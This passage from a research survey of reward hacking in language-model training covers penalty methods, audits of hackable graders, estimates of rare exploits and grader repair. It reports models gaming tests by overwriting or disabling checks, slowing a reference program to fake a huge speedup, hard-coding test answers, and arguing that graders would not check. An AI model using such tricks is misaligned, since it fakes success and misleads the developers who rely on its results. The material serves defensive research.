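| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

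Any penalty was far better than none, and the χ² penalty on visited states had its clearest advantage for glucose. However, these results use the best coefficient for each kind of penalty, which the researchers chose using the true reward, and a developer normally can't see the true reward.

### When the reference policy already cheats

The guarantee compares the trained policy with the starting policy, so it is weak when the starting policy is poor. If the starting policy solves 10% of the puzzles and cheats on the rest, a trained policy that does the same isn't reward hacking by this definition. If the starting policy solves none, no policy can do worse, so even one that overwrites every test wouldn't count as reward hacking. The correlation is also undefined in that case, because the true reward never varies across the starting policy's attempts.

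In a less extreme case, the reference policy solves half the puzzles, cheats on 1% and fails the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.98. If training removes the failures and keeps the ratio of 50 honest solutions to each cheat, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.80 standard deviations, and the real gain is 0.96. But the bound doesn't rule out a policy that always cheats and so solves no puzzles. For that policy, it allows a loss of 1.01 standard deviations, and the real loss is 1.

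Under the theory, the penalty should be stronger when the reference cheats more, because cheating lowers the correlation. In this example, the recommended coefficient is about 0.10, and it rises to 0.28 if the reference cheats on 10% of the puzzles. But engineers have to notice the cheating to know that they need a stronger penalty. If it happens once in 10,000 attempts and they carefully check 1,000, there is a 90% chance that they see no cheating, measure a perfect correlation and conclude that they need no penalty.

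In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They can calculate this worst reward directly for any given policy. The result is again a χ² penalty, with a correction for how much proxy reward the policy earns. In experiments, their method gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true rewards.

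The worst case can be arbitrarily bad for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, since no data constrain it there, and this should discourage the policy from trying such behaviour. In practice, a second network has to estimate how unfamiliar each action is. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some unseen regions because that network had too little training. The worst case for common behaviour is limited, because a reward that rated it very low would break the assumed correlation. The method is therefore somewhat lenient towards an exploit that the reference policy uses often. Researchers also still have to choose the correlation themselves.

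Cohen and colleagues argue that removing every example of cheating from the training data would not guarantee a safe reference policy. They consider an ideal predictor that has learned to imitate trustworthy people. Its training data can't settle what those people would do in a new situation, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take, and more to actions that are simple to describe. If a plan for getting maximum reward takes 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor gives it a probability of at least about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. A reinforcement learner can then amplify that plan with limited KL divergence from the predictor, and the bound on this divergence doesn't depend directly on how much human behaviour the predictor was trained on.

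Real language models aren't ideal predictors, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. They found that Mixtral, an open language model, tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that reinforcement learning exploited this despite the penalty. They propose replacing the reference with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything the person might do. The ideal version can't be computed, and they don't yet have the tools to test an approximation.

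## Testing a reward against an informed searcher

To decide whether to use a penalty, and which one, engineers need some idea of which exploits the model can find. They can test for this before training, but finding no exploits is reassuring only about searchers similar to the one they used.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how much a reward's hackability depends on the searcher. The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. A language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the project's own fix on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same prompt and tests, hacked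 57.8% on average over three runs. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate "describes the tests and the attacker together".

Both figures probably overestimate what a model would exploit during training. The prompt showed the attacker the first 30 lines of the real fix, and without them Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. Some of the differing patches may also be legitimate alternatives. Counting only patches that differ from the real fix on an input mentioned in the bug report gives rates of 8.2% and 21.8%, about the same ratio as between the original figures.

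### What each kind of test can miss

The test that takes the least compute is to train a small model on the reward and see whether it starts hacking. Any exploit it finds is real, but a clean run is much weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because small models miss many exploits. EleutherAI stopped studying Qwen 3 4B because the model failed to find many types of exploit. The 1.5B model also hacked far less than the 14B model on the flawed tests that Beigi and colleagues used.

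Training a small model can still reveal an obvious loophole. Qwen3-4B found one in a coding environment where the model can write its own `run_tests()` function, a loophole that Deng and colleagues also used. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. In every training run without countermeasures, hacked answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time in evaluation. Only sampling the model before training would have been a worse test, because at a rate of 0.09%, 500 answers have a 64% chance of containing no attempts.

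A stronger test is to ask the intended model to find exploits, which measures its ability to find them regardless of its inclination. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly recommends that outside evaluators have the model under test probe its sandbox for weaknesses before the evaluation begins. One run isn't enough, though. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in Rajan's three runs but 35 different tasks in total, so each run missed six or seven that another run found. The model may also solve the task by mistake. When Rajan withheld the real fix, 31% of the patches that passed as "exploits" turned out to be that fix.

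The result also depends on what the attacker can see. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics processor programs. Its grader calculates speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. One attacker that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the grader reported a speedup of nearly 94,000 times. Attackers with access to the code used this trick twice, while attackers without access never found it in 49 attempts. Zero in 49 is still compatible with a true rate as high as 6%, and a normal training run would find even an exploit a hundred times rarer.

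Developers can also finetune a copy of the model on known exploits before asking it to find new ones. EleutherAI's finetuned models still missed about two-thirds of the new types, even though these resembled the types in training, since all were flaws in how solutions to short programming problems were checked. A copy trained this way is a good test for exploits similar to known ones, but it may not be reliable for other kinds.

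Human reviewers can read the scoring code and look for what it fails to check, so they don't depend on what any model would try, but they miss things too. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and confirmed exploits on 23. In one, the program was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

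Rajan also tested graders without an attacker, by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows, and running the graders on the results. Of 40 graders for scientific tasks, five accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. An AI agent told to cheat had failed on all 61 tasks it finished from the same collection, including four of the five with these faulty graders. Damaging outputs reveals careless checking, but it would not show that an agent can edit the test file.

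### Estimating exploits too rare to see

A model that finds an exploit when asked may use it unprompted once in a hundred attempts or once in a billion. The exploit will probably appear during training only in the first case. In April 2026, EleutherAI published an attempt to estimate such rates without drawing billions of samples.

The method is *importance sampling*. It draws from a source that produces the rare event more often, and then gives each case a weight that corrects for this. EleutherAI applied it to the opening words of a model's reasoning:

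estimated exploit rate = average of *E* × *p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)

Here *y* is an opening written by a helper model, which writes it with probability *q*(*y*). The model under test would write the same opening with probability *p*(*y*). The researchers make the tested model continue from the opening, and *E* is 1 if it then uses an exploit and 0 otherwise. If the helper writes an opening one time in ten and the tested model would write it one time in 100,000, each exploit that follows counts as a ten-thousandth of an exploit.

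A good helper has to write openings that lead to exploits but still sound like the tested model. EleutherAI's method, *reasoning interpolation*, finetunes a copy of the tested model on problems paired directly with exploits, leaving out the reasoning. When the copy is then allowed to reason, it tends to reason towards an exploit in a style that the finetuning barely changed. Given the copy's five-word openings, the tested model went on to exploit 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude led to exploits only 0.5% of the time and were typically several hundred thousand times less probable under the tested model.

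The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B at successive points as they finetuned it on examples of exploits. They chose finetuning over reinforcement learning partly because it let them run many more experiments. They compared the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling on types of exploit absent from the training examples.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
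| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The first estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000. For a run of 51,200 rollouts, it implies a chance of about one in 6,500 of seeing any exploit, while the measured rate implies about 15 exploits. The measured rate is based on only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but even a tenfold error in it would not explain the difference. The last estimate is above 1, which is impossible for a probability and indicates how noisy the method is.

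EleutherAI had more success with the trend, using the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit a model would eventually use more than 10% of the time. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the exploit passed 10% ranks above a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and reasoning interpolation scored a perfect 1.0. Openings from an unrelated finetuned model scored 0.82, and Claude's scored 0.52.

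The test had only 16 cases, however, and eight of the ten negative ones came from training on unrelated data. EleutherAI acknowledges that the task was mostly to distinguish a model that was learning to cheat from one that wasn't. A developer would need to predict which exploits will spread within a single reinforcement learning run, and would have to know those exploits already to train the helper. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't yet certify that a run is unlikely to produce a reward hacker.

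### Exploits that begin by accident

The estimates were low because the helper's openings reasoned about cheating, and the tested model's early exploits mostly didn't come from such reasoning. EleutherAI searched the reasoning before each unprompted exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". These words were missing for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6 and 35 of the 56 at checkpoint 15, so the early exploits looked accidental. By checkpoint 44, they were missing for only 32 of 192, and the exploits looked deliberate.

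This is evidence against the idea that a pretrained model starts to hack by remembering a trick, deciding to use it and being rewarded. Two earlier cases also count against it. The model trained by Beigi and colleagues at first defended its trick as a proper solution, and a Qwen model on the arithmetic puzzle reached a wrong total and then wrote that total in place of the target. If exploits often begin like this, asking a model to cheat doesn't test how it will first come to cheat, and searching its reasoning for talk of cheating would miss most of the early cases.

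The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, though. A model can plan an exploit without using any of the listed words. The model may also have read the hints in EleutherAI's problems as part of the task. It was trained to imitate exploits, which could teach it to write such code without working out why the code passes. Reinforcement learning might produce a different mixture.

Harder exploits may need more deliberation. Four types of exploit, mostly complicated ones, never appeared in ordinary sampling before checkpoint 25. When they did appear, their estimated rate (8.1 × 10⁻⁴) was close to the measured rate (9.9 × 10⁻⁴). We would expect this if the model reached them mainly by reasoning about the exploit, but the estimates for other types were improving at about the same time.

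Even if exploits start by accident, prior knowledge can still play a large role, because it affects which accidents are likely. A model that has read a lot of code can accidentally write a function that always returns `True`, which a random typist would almost never do. EleutherAI's finding weakens the claim that exploits begin as a deliberate use of knowledge, but not the claim that knowledge makes them easier to find.

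### Closing the exploits that a test finds

Once a test has found an exploit, engineers can close it, as Anthropic did on a large scale in 2026. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was building them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and let those back into training only after they had been repaired and had passed a new certification. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since fixed or removed many of the environments where models justified risky behaviour by saying the task was only a simulation. It added that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

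Developers usually start by fixing the exploits a model is most likely to use, because tests find those. Suppose a model uses one exploit once in 100 attempts, another once in 10,000 and a third once in a million. Closing the first cuts the hack rate a hundredfold, but the model will still use the second about five times in a run of 51,200 rollouts.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how hackable graders remain after repair. They used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. First, they moved each grader into a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files. Then GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model that could see the grader's source code, attacked the grader and fixed the flaws it had exploited, repeating this for up to 15 rounds. Finally, they asked a stronger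 model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat, and varied what it knew.

| What Claude Opus 5 knew | Successful attacks before | After isolating the grader | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Retesting with the documented exploits alone would make these graders look nearly secure. After the repairs, Opus 5 did worse with the list of exploits than without it, perhaps because it wasted effort on tricks that no longer worked. But when it could read the code, it still succeeded in most attempts.

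A task on the astronomy library Astropy shows why the repairs took so many rounds. The attacker disabled the function that compared answers, so the repair added an independent one. The attacker overwrote that too, and the next repair moved the comparison into the test itself. The attacker then fabricated answers, skipped tests and ended the program early, each of which needed its own repair. Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 attacks per task and making a single repair, with the same safeguards for honest solutions. Opus 5's attacks then succeeded 83.3% of the time when it could see the code, compared with 63.1% after repeated repair.

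Those safeguards matter because a repair can also reject good work. Opus 5's success rate at solving the tasks honestly was 93.1% before any repair, 71.2% after repairs without the safeguards, and 91.2% after repairs with them. Rajan found that the correct fix failed 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to block exploits. In one set of repairs, a language model judged seven of eight hackable tasks to be secure, but running the tests confirmed only one. A task that no honest solution can pass is also dangerous, because only exploits earn reward on it. Anthropic lists such tasks, along with environments open to cheating, among the disproportionately large causes of misaligned behaviour.

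### Intervening during training

Developers can also watch for exploits during the run and respond to them. In the `run_tests()` environment, researchers tried penalising answers that a monitor flagged as hacks, or leaving those answers out of the update. With perfectly accurate flags, penalties kept hacking at about zero, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Leaving the flagged answers out worked almost as well, with 0.9% hacking. Perfect flags were possible only because the researchers knew the exploit in advance and had a complete set of tests.

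Less accurate monitors often worked too, but they somewhat reduced honest performance. Most runs showed little or no hacking, while a few reached hack rates of 40% to 60%. With only three runs of each kind, it is hard to say how likely such high rates are. A monitor's penalty also becomes part of the reward, so a policy may learn to satisfy the monitor as well as the tests.

Another option is to return to an earlier version of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned these habits.

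### Assuming that the policy knows the grader

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. Under this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, they don't have to guess what each attacker has found out. Designers of rewards could likewise assume that the policy has read the grader's code, and call a reward safe only if the policy still can't hack it.

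Models already reason about their graders. Anthropic examined training episodes in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In 42% of them, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. In one example, it accepted that force-quitting a program technically broke the rules, but noted that the grading covered only the final state of a file. Such arguments appeared in roughly one training episode in a hundred.

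Assuming an informed attacker also leads to better repairs, even against attackers who know only the task. Zeng and colleagues had a model search for exploits with and without the grader's code. Opus 5, knowing only the task, later succeeded in 12.1% of attacks when the search had used the code and 25.8% when it had not.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues more generally, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that if an adversary can't make something happen on purpose, it won't happen by chance either. This is true of an ideal adversary, but developers have to test with real ones, whose failures are weaker evidence. For example, blind search found the million-point bug in Q\*bert, which the game's own developers didn't know about.

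Carlini also makes the best case against adopting the standard. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years on a simple version of the problem, making image classifiers robust to tiny changes chosen by an attacker, but progress on a standard benchmark levelled off. Carlini reduced one published defence's accuracy from 92% to 5% by changing a single character in the attack code. He advises safety researchers to choose problems that don't include full adversarial robustness, because otherwise "you're going to lose". The 63.1% in the table above is not encouraging either, and the corresponding figure on KernelBench after repair was 81.1%.

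The comparison with cryptography also fails because most graders have no secret key. A cipher can stay secure after its design is published because its security depends on a short key that is easy to replace. Some graders could have a similar secret. A grader for a sorting function can draw new random lists after the model submits its code, so knowing how the grader works doesn't help the model predict the lists. The draw must be truly unpredictable, because Rajan describes a program that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table. Fresh inputs also help only where a program can compute or check the right answer, which is easy for sorting and much harder for a research report.

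If developers can't make a reward fully robust, they may settle for delaying hacking. An exploit that would have taken over only after the last step of a training run does no harm in that run. Deng and colleagues used their simulator's forecasts to postpone hacking substantially without closing the loophole. Anthropic's rollback was also a kind of delay, since it gave engineers time to change the environments before the model trained in them again.

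Delay is a reasonable aim for a single run of known length if the developers have tested the model and someone is monitoring the run. But environments often outlast the runs they were built for, and the next model may start out closer to finding the exploit. Zhong and colleagues have published 3,632 transcripts of agents cheating on 323 tasks to help others build better defences. If later models are trained on those transcripts, they will start with detailed examples of how to cheat on these tasks.
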